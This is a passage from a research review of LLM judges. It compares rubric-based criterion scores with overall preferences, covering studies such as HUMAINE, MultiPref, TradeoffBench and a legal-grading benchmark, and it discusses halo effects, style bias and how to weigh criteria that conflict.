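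If both answers win equally often and the errors are balanced, an accuracy of 82 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual winners, or 41 percent of the variance. Using the formula's probabilities instead of its predicted winners would raise this somewhat. Even with 87 attributes and much newer judges, a weighted sum still leaves much of the variance unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance may again be noise, since each judge gave its overall verdict only once, with the answers in one order.

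### When people score the criteria

Human raters' overall verdicts can be much closer to their own criterion scores. Pan and colleagues analysed HUMAINE, a dataset in which people in the United States and Britain compare two language models. Participants choose a winner or a tie overall and on each of four criteria: task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety.

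In 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons, one model dominated the other on the four criteria. When participants also named an overall winner in these comparisons, they chose the dominated model only 0.87 percent of the time. Those choices may reflect mistakes or a quality that the four criteria don't cover.

To settle some of the conflicts, Pan and colleagues required each criterion's weight to be between 0.2 and 0.4, with the four weights adding up to 1. If three criteria favour one model and the fourth favours the other, the first model wins, because the three weights total at least 0.6 and the fourth is at most 0.4. If two criteria favour one model, one favours the other and the last is tied, both sides can have a total weight of 0.4, so the rule gives no winner. Equal weights would settle this case too, in favour of the model that wins on two criteria.

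| Criterion scores | Comparisons | With an overall winner | Winner differs from the rule's | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 22,437 | 196 | 0.9% |
| Three against one | 756 | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
| Two against one, one tied | 2,222 | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

The error rate rises as the scores become more evenly divided, as expected if participants weight the criteria differently or if small differences in importance decide close cases. An equal-weight sum gives a tie in the remaining 3,715 comparisons. Overall, in comparisons where the participant has a winner, equal weights give the same winner in 92 percent, the other model in 2 percent and a tie in 6 percent.

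The three-against-one conflicts also give a rough idea of whether participants treated safety as a veto. When three criteria favoured one model and only trust, ethics and safety favoured the other, participants still chose the first model in 211 of 225 cases, or 94 percent. When a different criterion was the exception, they sided with the majority in 97 percent of cases. Safety may therefore carry slightly more weight than the other criteria, but the other three together usually outweighed it. The scores record only which model was better, not by how much, so most of the safety differences may have been minor, and participants might still reject a dangerous answer.

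### When the scores come from someone else

These results show that people's verdicts agree with their own criterion scores. But a grading system usually gets its scores from someone or something other than the person whose preference it is supposed to match. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and give an overall preference.

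Pan and colleagues compared the overall preferences of 80 raters with the winners given by the dominance rule, which they applied first to each rater's own criterion scores and then to the average scores of the other three raters. In 2,707 comparisons, the rater preferred one answer and the rule gave a winner both times. The rule's winner differed from the rater's preference in 16 of these comparisons (0.6 percent) when it was based on the rater's own scores, and in 780 (28.8 percent) when it was based on the other raters' scores.

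Averaging did not cause the increase. In a further test on 2,175 comparisons, replacing a rater's scores with those of a single other rater raised disagreement from 0.55 to 29.9 percent. Using the average of three raters' scores gave slightly less disagreement, at 27.1 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

Much of the gap probably reflects ordinary disagreement about which answer is better. If another rater's scores favour answer A on every criterion where the answers differ, she almost certainly preferred A overall, so her criterion scores add little information beyond her verdict. The 30 percent is therefore probably close to the rate at which two raters prefer opposite answers on these pairs.

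A rater's own criterion scores may predict her overall preference well when another rater's scores do not. One explanation is that raters notice different things about the answers and base their preferences on what they notice. Another is that a halo effect brings their scores into line with their preferences. Either would produce this result, so replacing one rater's scores with another's cannot show which explanation is right.

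The frequency of dominance in HUMAINE is consistent with a halo effect but does not establish one. Four criteria with three possible results each give 81 combinations, and one model dominates in 30 of them, or 37 percent. The actual share was more than twice that, but the better model may really be better on most criteria. A stronger test would have some raters score the criteria without giving an overall verdict, then check whether their scores are less uniform than those of raters who give one.

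Pan and colleagues used LLM judges in place of the other rater, comparing their criterion scores with the overall preference of one randomly chosen MultiPref rater. In 153 cases, one answer dominated the other on GPT-6.1-sol's scores and the rater had a preference. The rater preferred the dominated answer in 55 of these cases, or 36 percent. With Qwen3.8-27B's scores, it was 93 of 257, also 36 percent. The results were almost the same when the models gave only criterion scores, without an overall verdict in the same output.

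These figures look worse than the 30 percent for a human rater's scores, but the comparison is only suggestive because the pairs were different and included a fixed share of conflicts. In each of these cases, a weighted sum with any positive weights picks the answer the rater did not prefer.

The judges also missed trade-offs that people agreed on. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs in which all four raters agreed which answer was better on at least one criterion and which was better on another. When the judges were shown each pair in both orders, GPT-6.1-sol's scores had one answer dominating in 16 of 45 valid outputs, and Qwen3.8-27B's in 35 of 46. A formula applied to those scores would treat a comparison that involves a trade-off as an easy one.

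Cao and colleagues made a similar substitution between LLM judges. They replaced each judge's attribute judgements with those of Qwen3.5-27B but kept the weights that best fitted the judge's own verdicts. The formula's accuracy in predicting those verdicts fell from 82.2 to 73.9 percent. Replacing the weights instead lowered it only to 79.9 percent. Cao and colleagues caution that the two changes differ in size, so the result does not show that judgements generally matter more than weights.

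### The same scores and different winners

Judges sometimes agree on which answer is better on individual criteria but disagree on which is better overall. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, 19 judges compared two answers about working out at home. All 19 found answer B more specific. On insightfulness, 18 judges gave the same verdict regardless of the order of the answers, and all 18 favoured A. Overall, 8 of the 19 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B.

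Two of the 87 attributes could easily miss whatever decided the overall verdict. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which two judges had given consistent judgements on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5 percent of these cases. Noise could account for this, since two judges who would otherwise agree will differ that often if each independently reverses its verdict about 8 percent of the time.

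Noise alone does not seem to explain why fitted weights differ between judges. When Cao and colleagues fitted a judge's weights separately on two halves of its data, the results were very similar, with a reliability of at least 0.91 after a standard correction for the smaller samples. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average, and at 0.58 when every judge's weights were fitted using the same set of attribute judgements. In that second analysis, Gemma-4-31B's verdicts depended more on instruction-following than on correctness, and Gemma-3-27B's more on empathy than on correctness.

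Cao and colleagues also argue that judges mostly agree about the attributes. When two judges chose different winners, their attribute judgements still matched 85.9 percent of the time. But that figure counts only judgements that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement on attributes (76.5 percent) was no higher than agreement on winners (76.7 percent). Agreement was also much lower on some attributes that strongly affect the verdict. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64 percent of the time. Many of their disagreements may therefore be about the facts.

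People can also agree on individual criteria and still disagree on the overall verdict. In a study by Cao and colleagues, seven people judged 23 pairs, and two raters agreed 92 percent of the time on attributes but only 62 percent of the time on the winner. However, the researchers had picked pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and LLM judges disagreed on nearly all of them. The raters also chose the winner before judging the attributes, which could have influenced their answers.

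MultiPref contains 23 pairs in which the criteria favoured different answers and all four raters agreed on the direction of every criterion. In 7 of these pairs, at least two raters preferred opposite answers overall. In 4 of those 7, raters with opposite preferences had given identical scores, including how strongly each criterion favoured an answer. A halo effect would have pushed their scores apart, so they must have weighted the three criteria differently, considered something the criteria leave out, or made a mistake. Pan and colleagues found no opposite preferences in the 50 other pairs with full agreement on direction, where one answer dominated or the two were equal on every criterion.

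## Controlled tests with conflicting criteria

When judges disagree about ordinary answers, it is hard to tell whether they noticed different faults or weighed the same faults differently. Some researchers avoid this problem by deliberately writing answers that are better on one criterion and worse on another, so they know each answer's strengths and flaws in advance.

### Planted flaws

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day, while the one in broken English recommends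 exercise and sleep.

GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64 percent.

| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
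| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Both models rated answers with major factual errors above factually correct answers with poor grammar. The experts ranked the two types in the opposite order, by more than 200 points. The models also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, partly because the prompt included an instruction to consider the level of detail.

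Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found cases where it mentioned major errors in a long answer but still preferred it to a short correct one. They then asked GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language in separate queries. On accuracy alone, it rated the ungrammatical answers at 1018 and those with major errors at 794.

Wu and Aji recommend keeping the three ratings separate. Averaging them equally would again put the answers with major errors ahead, by 905 to 829, because GPT-4's language ratings span 950 points and its accuracy ratings only 454. Accuracy would need just over twice the weight of each of the other two ratings to reverse the order.

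### Hidden priorities

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden priorities in judges on Arena-Hard Auto. The judges scored the same five criteria as in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* and gave an overall preference, without instructions on how to weight the criteria. Across models, style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges reweight the criteria in favour of style. But this is weak evidence because the criteria correlate with one another, the same problem that affected the fitted weights.

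Their experiment with altered answers is more informative. They changed all of the top-scoring model's answers in the same way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible, with all factual claims kept | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The score is a win rate against a baseline model. If the original answers had won half of their comparisons, the false answers would have won 43.5 percent and the sarcastic ones 2 percent.

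However, a judge can overlook one false fact more easily than sarcasm, which affects the whole answer. If GPT-4o-mini detected the false fact in only one answer out of five, a 13 percent average loss would mean a 65 percent loss in those answers. The experiment therefore shows that style had a much larger effect on the score, but not that the judge gave less weight to the errors it detected.

More recent judges seem less sensitive to length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but cautions that the measurement used one rubric and one way of varying length. Formatting still affects judgements. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain text with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version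 73 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for two human annotators.

That test used identical content, so it cannot show how large an error would have to be to outweigh good formatting. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) comes closer to a real conflict by varying both the substance and the presentation of research ideas. The judges struggled most when weaker substance was combined with more persuasive presentation.

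An LLM judge's own priorities can still affect its choice when it is told which criterion should decide. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), judges from the Qwen3 family received an explicit criterion for choosing between two answers. They were consistently less accurate when the criterion favoured the answer that most people would reject.

### Recognising a conflict

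A judge cannot weigh conflicting criteria sensibly if it misjudges them individually. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models assess individual criteria when judging answers to questions about images. Annotators compared answers on one criterion at a time, and the criteria conflicted in 315 of the final benchmark's 425 pairs. The best judges got every criterion right in only 33 percent of open-ended pairs and 53 percent of reasoning pairs.

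Each pair had a little over three criteria on average. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to per-criterion accuracies of about 72 and 83 percent. The benchmark is also harder than ordinary grading, because Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs where three strong judges agreed on the overall winner.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned before answering were 5 to 12 percentage points more consistent on difficult chat questions when exposed to various biases. But Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at recognising trade-offs between criteria.

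### When a rubric determines a winner

A judge may lack the information to choose a winner even with correct scores on every criterion. Cao and colleagues point out that a rubric names criteria but can leave the judge to decide their relative importance. Under a test proposed by Pan and colleagues, a rubric determines a winner only if the same answer wins under every set of weights the rubric permits.

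With $d_k$ again as A's score on criterion $k$ minus B's, let $W$ contain all the permitted sets of weights, each adding up to 1. The possible gaps between the two totals then run from the smallest to the largest value of the weighted difference:

$$\left[\min_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k d_k,\ \max_{w\in W}\sum_k w_k d_k\right].$$

A wins if both ends are above zero, and B wins if both are below zero. Otherwise, the rubric does not determine a winner.

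Take the two answers about getting to campus, each of which meets two criteria that the other fails. The differences are $+1, +1, -1, -1$. If each of the first answer's strengths has weight $a$, each of the second's has weight $0.5-a$, and the gap is

$$2a-2(0.5-a)=4a-1.$$

The two weightings compared earlier, $a=0.35$ and $a=0.15$, give gaps of 0.40 and −0.40. If a rubric permits any $a$ from 0.15 to 0.35, the gap can fall anywhere in $[-0.40, 0.40]$, so the rubric does not determine the winner.

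A rubric writer can settle this pair without giving exact weights. Requiring $a$ to be at least 0.30 narrows the interval to $[0.20, 0.40]$, so the first answer wins. Narrowing the permitted weights can settle more pairs, but it cannot reverse a winner that the wider range already determined.

The limits can also differ between criteria. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, safety has extra protection but not a veto, because its weight can be up to 0.55, while the three other criteria can have up to 0.40 each. Suppose three criteria favour answer A and one favours answer B. A's smallest possible lead is 1 minus twice the largest weight allowed on the criterion that favours B. If that criterion is not safety, the lead is at least 0.20 and A wins. If it is safety, the lead could be as low as −0.10, so the rubric does not determine which answer wins.

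### Instructions to withhold a verdict

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges withhold a verdict when they should. A program generates simple problems, such as additions and unit conversions, and answers that pass or fail each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly say that 66 is larger than 11. One includes the two required supporting facts but is too long, while the other is short enough but leaves out one of the facts.

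In the main test, the judges received a list showing whether A was better, B was better or the two were equal on each criterion. They did not see the answers or the names of the criteria. Their instructions were to choose a winner only if one answer dominated the other, to return "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters took the test without reasoning first. All six correctly judged all 2,566 pairs where one answer dominated and all 289 pairs where the two were equal. But they also chose a winner in some of the 1,345 conflicts, from 9 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 81 percent for GLM-4-9B.

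Most of these choices depended on the order of the answers. The six models chose a winner 2,233 times, but picked the same answer after A and B swapped places in only 577 cases. GLM-4-9B chose the first answer in both orders for 766 pairs.

In all 577 stable choices, the models chose the answer that was better on more criteria. That answer also wins under an equal-weight sum, which the instructions did not allow. But the models did not know what the criteria were, so they had little other basis for choosing. The result does not show that they would weight correctness and brevity equally if they could tell them apart.

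Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on the five criteria, in several formats. With reasoning enabled, the models wrongly chose a winner in 2 of 9,720 conflict judgements, compared with 2,075 without reasoning. The format also affected the error rate. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose a winner in 79 percent of conflicts when the results were listed with verbal labels and 8 percent when they were in a table.

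Having to read the answers made the task even harder for smaller models. Pan and colleagues gave reasoning judges the same rule and the full text of 200 conflict pairs, each shown in both orders. Qwen3-8B wrongly chose a winner in 84 of the 400 judgements and Qwen3.8-27B in 31. GPT-6.1-sol, the only frontier model tested, made no such errors.

### Full answers without a trade-off rule

GPT-6.1-sol behaved differently when the instructions gave no rule for trade-offs. Pan and colleagues asked it to compare the same answers on each criterion and then give an overall assessment, which could still be "underdetermined". It chose a winner in 176 of the 400 conflict judgements (44 percent), although its own comparisons showed a conflict in all 176.

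| Criteria favouring each answer | Judgements | Winner chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

This time GPT-6.1-sol could read what the criteria were. Whenever one answer was better on more criteria than the other and the model chose a winner, it chose that answer. Of the two answers about the capital of France, the same rule would choose the one that names the wrong city, because it also has a heading and a friendly closing.

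Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for choosing a winner without stating the trade-off behind the choice. GPT-6.1-sol did this in 119 of 400 judgements (29.8 percent). Some of these responses described the criteria or stated a bare preference, and 52 contained only the comparisons and a verdict. When the model did give a reason for the trade-off, it was usually that one answer met more criteria.

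GPT-6.1-sol left out the premise less often with more natural material. On answers from MultiPref, it chose a winner in 36 of the 37 conflicts it reported and stated a premise in 29 of those 36. The high rate of unstated premises on TradeoffBench may therefore come partly from its short, mechanical answers, which give a judge little to discuss. When Pan and colleagues removed the rule, they also changed both the instructions and the output format, so the test cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

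### Whether the judge should supply the trade-off

One could reply that a holistic judge is meant to choose a winner in these cases. A person who asks which answer is better overall wants the judge to weigh the criteria, including in cases the rubric writer did not foresee. Sadler's argument about student work supports this, since he thinks the qualities that matter depend on the piece. A judge that returned "underdetermined" for every conflict would also be of little use for ranking models.

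Pan and colleagues accept judges supplying a trade-off when the instructions allow it. They even accept counting criteria, as long as the judge states that it is doing so. They worry that without a stated premise, nobody can tell which part of the verdict comes from the rubric and which the judge added.

A stated premise about how to weigh the criteria is useful because different trade-offs can produce the same verdict. Suppose two judges both prefer answer A, one because A is correct and the other because A meets more criteria. They will disagree on a later pair in which the incorrect answer meets more criteria. If the judges state their rules, a user who cares mainly about correctness can reject the second judge's rule before that happens. The user can also apply a judge's stated rule to its criterion scores and check that the result matches its verdict.

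But a judge's stated premise may not be what produced its verdict. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment denied that their liking for the lecturer had influenced their other ratings, and a judge's explanation could be similarly wrong. Testing whether the judge makes the same trade-off under different conditions is a better check than reading its explanation.

When Pan and colleagues simply asked the small models which TradeoffBench answer was better overall, swapping the order of the answers changed 22 to 65 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, after subtracting changes that also occurred on exact repeats. No single set of weights fitted all of any model's choices in the 895 conflicts they analysed, and they had to discard 13 to 32 percent of the choices to find one that fitted the rest. A judge might have good reasons to weight criteria differently for different questions,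 but not for different orderings of the same answers.

GPT-6.1-sol was much steadier. Without a trade-off rule, it chose the same answer in both orders for 73 of the 200 conflict pairs and chose a winner in only one order for 30. It never switched from one answer to the other. These results come from a recent preprint that tested one frontier model and used artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how the model weighs criteria in an essay or medical advice.

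## The same outputs graded by rubric and by preference

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026) compares the two methods on realistic legal work. Fifty-one practising lawyers graded documents written by a language model, using a rubric on some tasks and choosing the better of two versions on others.

### Thirty legal tasks

The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. One task is to redraft an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another is to prepare questions for jury selection. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

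To get versions of different quality, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Each prompt set the same level for analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions for each task at each level so that the results would not depend on one unusually good or bad text.

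For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level. She either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. Together they gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, or about 17 sets of three per task for each method.

The researchers then ranked the three levels for every task, once by average rubric total and once by fitting the preferences with the kind of model that comparative judgement uses in education. The rank correlation with the intended order, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal, averaged 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubric totals. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.494 to 1.021. Preferences were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison against 4.74 minutes per rubric score.

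These correlations are coarse because each task has only three levels to rank. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. If the orders were random, the average over 30 tasks would be 0 with a standard error of about 0.13, so the rubric totals did little better than chance.

GPT-5.4 also graded the versions by both methods. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 30, in which each method ranked the better version higher.

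| Correct order | Lawyers, preferences | Lawyers, rubric | GPT-5.4, preferences | GPT-5.4, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 28 | 18 | 26 | 15 |
| Excellent above good | 25 | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| Excellent above intermediate | 29 | 17 | 21 | 11 |

GPT-5.4's average correlation with the intended order was 0.421 for preferences and −0.250 for rubric totals. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the study reports only that the average correlation was 0.979 higher for preferences than for rubric totals. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average for its rubric totals must have been about 0.02 or less.

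The smaller model's preferences also came closer to the lawyers'. GPT-5.4-mini's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.611, and GPT-5.4's at 0.375. When the models and the lawyers both used the rubric, the correlations were only 0.242 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.200 for GPT-5.4.

### What the gap measures

The 0.908 describes the pooled preferences of about 17 lawyers per task. One lawyer's preference is much less reliable. The pooled preferences ordered neighbouring levels correctly 88 percent of the time, which a majority vote of 17 would match if each lawyer were right only 64 percent of the time. Smaller groups did worse. Lawyers with 12 to 15 years of experience, who completed fewer than three sets per task for each method, reached 0.549 with preferences and 0.169 with rubrics. Those with at least 20 years reached only 0.224 and −0.070. Preferences scored higher than rubrics in every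 experience group.

Pooling across lawyers doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers averaged the rubric scores over just as many lawyers. Differences in strictness don't explain it either, because each lawyer scored all three versions of a task, so a strict lawyer would lower all three totals.

Wrong weights are also an unlikely cause. All six qualities rose and fell together. If the rubric items had measured them accurately, the better version would usually have scored at least as high on every item and higher on some, so it would have won under any positive weights. More likely, the rubrics did not cover the qualities that varied, or scoring errors hid the differences.

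There is some evidence for both. Judgement and nuance are hard to turn into a checklist, and two memos can mention the same contract provision even if only one analyses it well. Claude also saw the same ten passages from the source documents at every level, so all three versions would probably fail an item that depended on any other passage. If the totals had differed consistently between levels, even in the wrong direction, GPT-5.4 and the lawyers should have ranked the versions similarly with the rubric, but they did not.

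As for scoring errors, lawyers who scored the same version with the rubric agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.442. Rubric evaluations that took longer than the median recovered the intended order better than quicker ones (0.233 against 0.001), whereas time made little difference to preferences (0.720 against 0.703). The researchers ruled out one explanation for the lawyers' results, that nearly every version scored close to the maximum, because the lawyers' scores were spread widely.

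The study changed two things at once, so it cannot show whether the rubric itself was the problem. The preferences were overall judgements made by comparing versions directly, while the rubric totals combined criterion scores given to each version separately. A lawyer who sees two memos side by side may notice a difference in depth that she would miss when scoring them one at a time. Separating the two effects would take at least two more conditions, such as an overall score for each version without a rubric and a side-by-side comparison on every rubric item.

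The intended order is also an imperfect standard. It records what the researchers asked Claude to write, and both of their checks on it relied on overall judgement. In one, a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the different ways of varying quality and found this one realistic. In the other, GPT-5.4 compared versions side by side, preferring "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. If the researchers had checked the levels with rubric totals, they might have concluded that the levels barely differed.

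GPT-5.4's results in the main test are hard to reconcile with that check. If it chose the excellent version 69 percent of the time on every task, a majority over 17 pairs would favour that version in about 95 percent of tasks. Its pooled preferences favoured it in 17 of 30, or 57 percent. Differences between the prompts may explain some of the gap. The prompt in the check told the model to prioritise legal accuracy, clarity and judgement, among other things, and not to reward length by itself, while the one in the main test asked only which answer better satisfied the task. GPT-5.4 may also consistently prefer the "good" version on certain tasks.

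The researchers also caution that Claude's prompt may have produced stylistic signs of quality that a reader can spot without following the legal argument. They add that real legal work is often strong in some respects and weak in others, which might suit rubrics better. The study did not deliberately include such trade-offs, so it provides little evidence of how lawyers would weigh one quality against another.

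The time advantage of comparison also depends on the number of comparisons. Three versions need either three comparisons or three rubric scores, so comparison is much faster. But comparative judgement needs 10 to 14 comparisons per piece for a reliability of 0.70. Since each comparison covers two pieces, this would take 10 to 13 minutes per piece at the lawyers' pace, as long as two or three rubric scores.

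Even so, the lawyers' preferences showed a difference between the versions that barely appeared in the rubric totals. Whether that difference was legal quality, style or both, the totals were a poor summary of what these lawyers preferred.

### Where a rubric helped

Gunjal and colleagues tested how a rubric affects LLM judges, separately from the effect of comparing answers. Their judges always rated one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and only the presence of the rubric changed.

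The test used 3,027 health questions from HealthBench, each with an answer that clinicians had approved. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a worse version of every answer, for example by removing a safety warning, replacing specific advice with generalities or adding outdated information. The researchers screened these versions by hand to make sure they were worse. A judge was correct on a pair if it rated the approved answer above the worse version.

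Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size, and the smaller judges gained the most. The judges scored each output against the whole rubric at once, so the result doesn't show that adding up criterion scores would have worked as well.

The model that wrote the best rubrics in this test had seen a reference answer, which graders often lack. The reference was probably the same approved answer that was supposed to win, so the rubrics may list exactly the warning or dose that o3 then removed. Rubrics written without a reference answer are a fairer test, and they also beat rating without a rubric, though by less.

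Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. On a scale of ten whole numbers, a judge could easily give 8 to both an answer and a slightly damaged copy, and a tie doesn't count as correct. A rubric that draws attention to the missing detail would separate them. That is a benefit, but a side-by-side comparison might provide it without a rubric.

These results are compatible with those from the lawyers. Gunjal and colleagues' edits often removed or changed specific content, which a rubric can list, but the legal prompts changed how deeply and carefully the model analysed a problem, and those qualities are much harder to list in advance.

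The clearest result for actual sums of criterion scores is still Shen and colleagues' test on JudgeBench, where the correct choice depends on which answer is objectively right. Summing did worse than direct judgement when the list of criteria was crude, but better on the same pairs when the list was refined.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* describes a case where people reached the same conclusion by rubric and by overall score. A model wrote research plans for 100 goals before and after training on rubric rewards. Twenty-five machine-learning experts assessed the plans, three to each pair, giving each plan an overall score from 1 to 10 and marking which rubric items it satisfied.

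| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score | 7.31 | 7.89 |
| Rubric items satisfied | 73.8% | 79.8% |

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of their assessments. Where all three agreed, it won 31 times and lost twice. They found its plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements, but judged them more feasible only 36.4 percent of the time and clearer to carry out only 43.7 percent of the time.

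The rubric scores probably agreed with the overall scores partly because the rubrics covered what the experts cared about. A model had extracted the items from published papers, and the experts rated 84 percent of them as at least necessary for a good plan. But the same people gave both kinds of score, so a halo effect could have made the scores more similar. The figures are also averages over 100 goals, so the two methods could often disagree about individual plans and still favour the same model overall, whereas the legal study checked the order separately for every task.

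### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

GPT-5.4 scored every item of a legal rubric in a single output. Scoring each item in a separate call might have produced better criterion scores by limiting halo effects between items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this choice on 5,003 output-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

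The three main LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each read either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. In both modes, the judges gave a separate verdict on every criterion, so neither mode was whole-list scoring.

They also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. It always reads the whole rubric in one request.

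The main conclusions were the same whether the LLM judges graded each criterion separately or the whole rubric at once. In either mode, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, even though the judges cost at least 16 times as much. Separate calls would therefore probably not have closed a gap as large as the one in the legal study. This evidence is indirect, because the benchmarks contain no long legal documents.

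The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. When the LLM judges graded one criterion at a time, 96 percent of their verdicts on Jev's most confident errors repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the roughly half expected if their errors were independent. On every benchmark set with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This matters for methods such as Lee and colleagues' CheckEval, which replaces ratings with yes-or-no checklists. Checklists can make judges agree more often, but judges that share errors can agree on a wrong answer.

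Some of the errors may reflect conventions that the criteria don't state. On most of the graded sets, every LLM judge scored outputs lower on average than the human raters did. A uniformly strict judge gives wrong scores but can still rank outputs correctly, because the strictness cancels out when two outputs are compared. Direct comparison and ranking by totals both avoid this problem, but it remains if an output has to reach a fixed pass mark.

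Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier tests with Autorubric, their grading software, also suggest that judges can learn such conventions from examples. On chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the assistants 78.0 percent of the time without examples and 80.7 percent with five. A small model that other researchers trained on the assistants' marks had reached 86.8 percent.

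A judge can match human labels without judging well. One of the sets in the decision-model study contains answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A baseline that used only the source of each answer matched 68.1 percent of the human labels. No judge did significantly better, even though the judges read the answers. If people consistently prefer one source, a judge can agree with them by recognising that source's style. The legal versions carry the same risk.

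### When each method agrees better with people

Coverage makes the largest difference in these studies. A rubric helped when it listed what set the better answer apart, as in the damaged health answers, and the legal rubrics probably failed because they did not. Rubrics with more items may cover more of these differences. The lawyers' rubric totals had an average correlation of 0.429 with the intended order in the litigation tasks, compared with −0.094 in the transactional tasks. Every litigation rubric has at least eight items, while half of the transactional ones have seven or fewer, and one has two. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and with 14 tasks in one group and 16 in the other, chance could account for part of the difference.

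Rubrics also seem to suit tasks that break down into checkable facts. On the chemistry and health sets, where every criterion is pass/fail, the three LLM judges in the decision-model study matched 70 to 80 percent of the human labels when they graded one criterion at a time. On essays by English learners, which human raters had scored on graded levels, the judges matched only 14 to 30 percent, while one human rater matched the others' rounded average 51 percent of the time. More levels make an exact match harder, so the sets are not directly comparable, but the gap between the judges and the human rater shows that the judges scored the essays poorly. For work like this, a sum adds up unreliable scores, and comparing whole texts may be better if the comparisons prove reliable.

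The strength of the judge affects the two rubric methods differently. Gunjal and colleagues found that small judges gained most from reading the whole list, perhaps because it gave them specific things to check. But summing scores works only if the judge gets most of the individual criteria right. In the Autorubric tests, on 80 chatbot conversations with model-written labels, Gemini-3-Flash gave the right verdict on 60.4 percent of criteria, GPT-5.4-nano on 51.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 19.4 percent. After correction for chance, Llama's agreement with the labels was practically zero, so the sum of its scores would be almost useless as a measure of quality.

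A stronger model does not necessarily agree more with people when it judges without a rubric, as GPT-5.4-mini's better agreement with the lawyers shows. Even a panel of strong models may be unreliable on single items. On the research plans, the majority verdict of three frontier models agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These studies show that a good rubric can improve an LLM judge and that a poor one can make it worse. None of them had judges use the same rubric both to score each criterion for a sum and to give one overall judgement, and then compared both results with people's overall preferences. They therefore don't show whether a formula or the judge should combine the criteria in a good rubric.

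## Fitting weights and combination rules to human preferences

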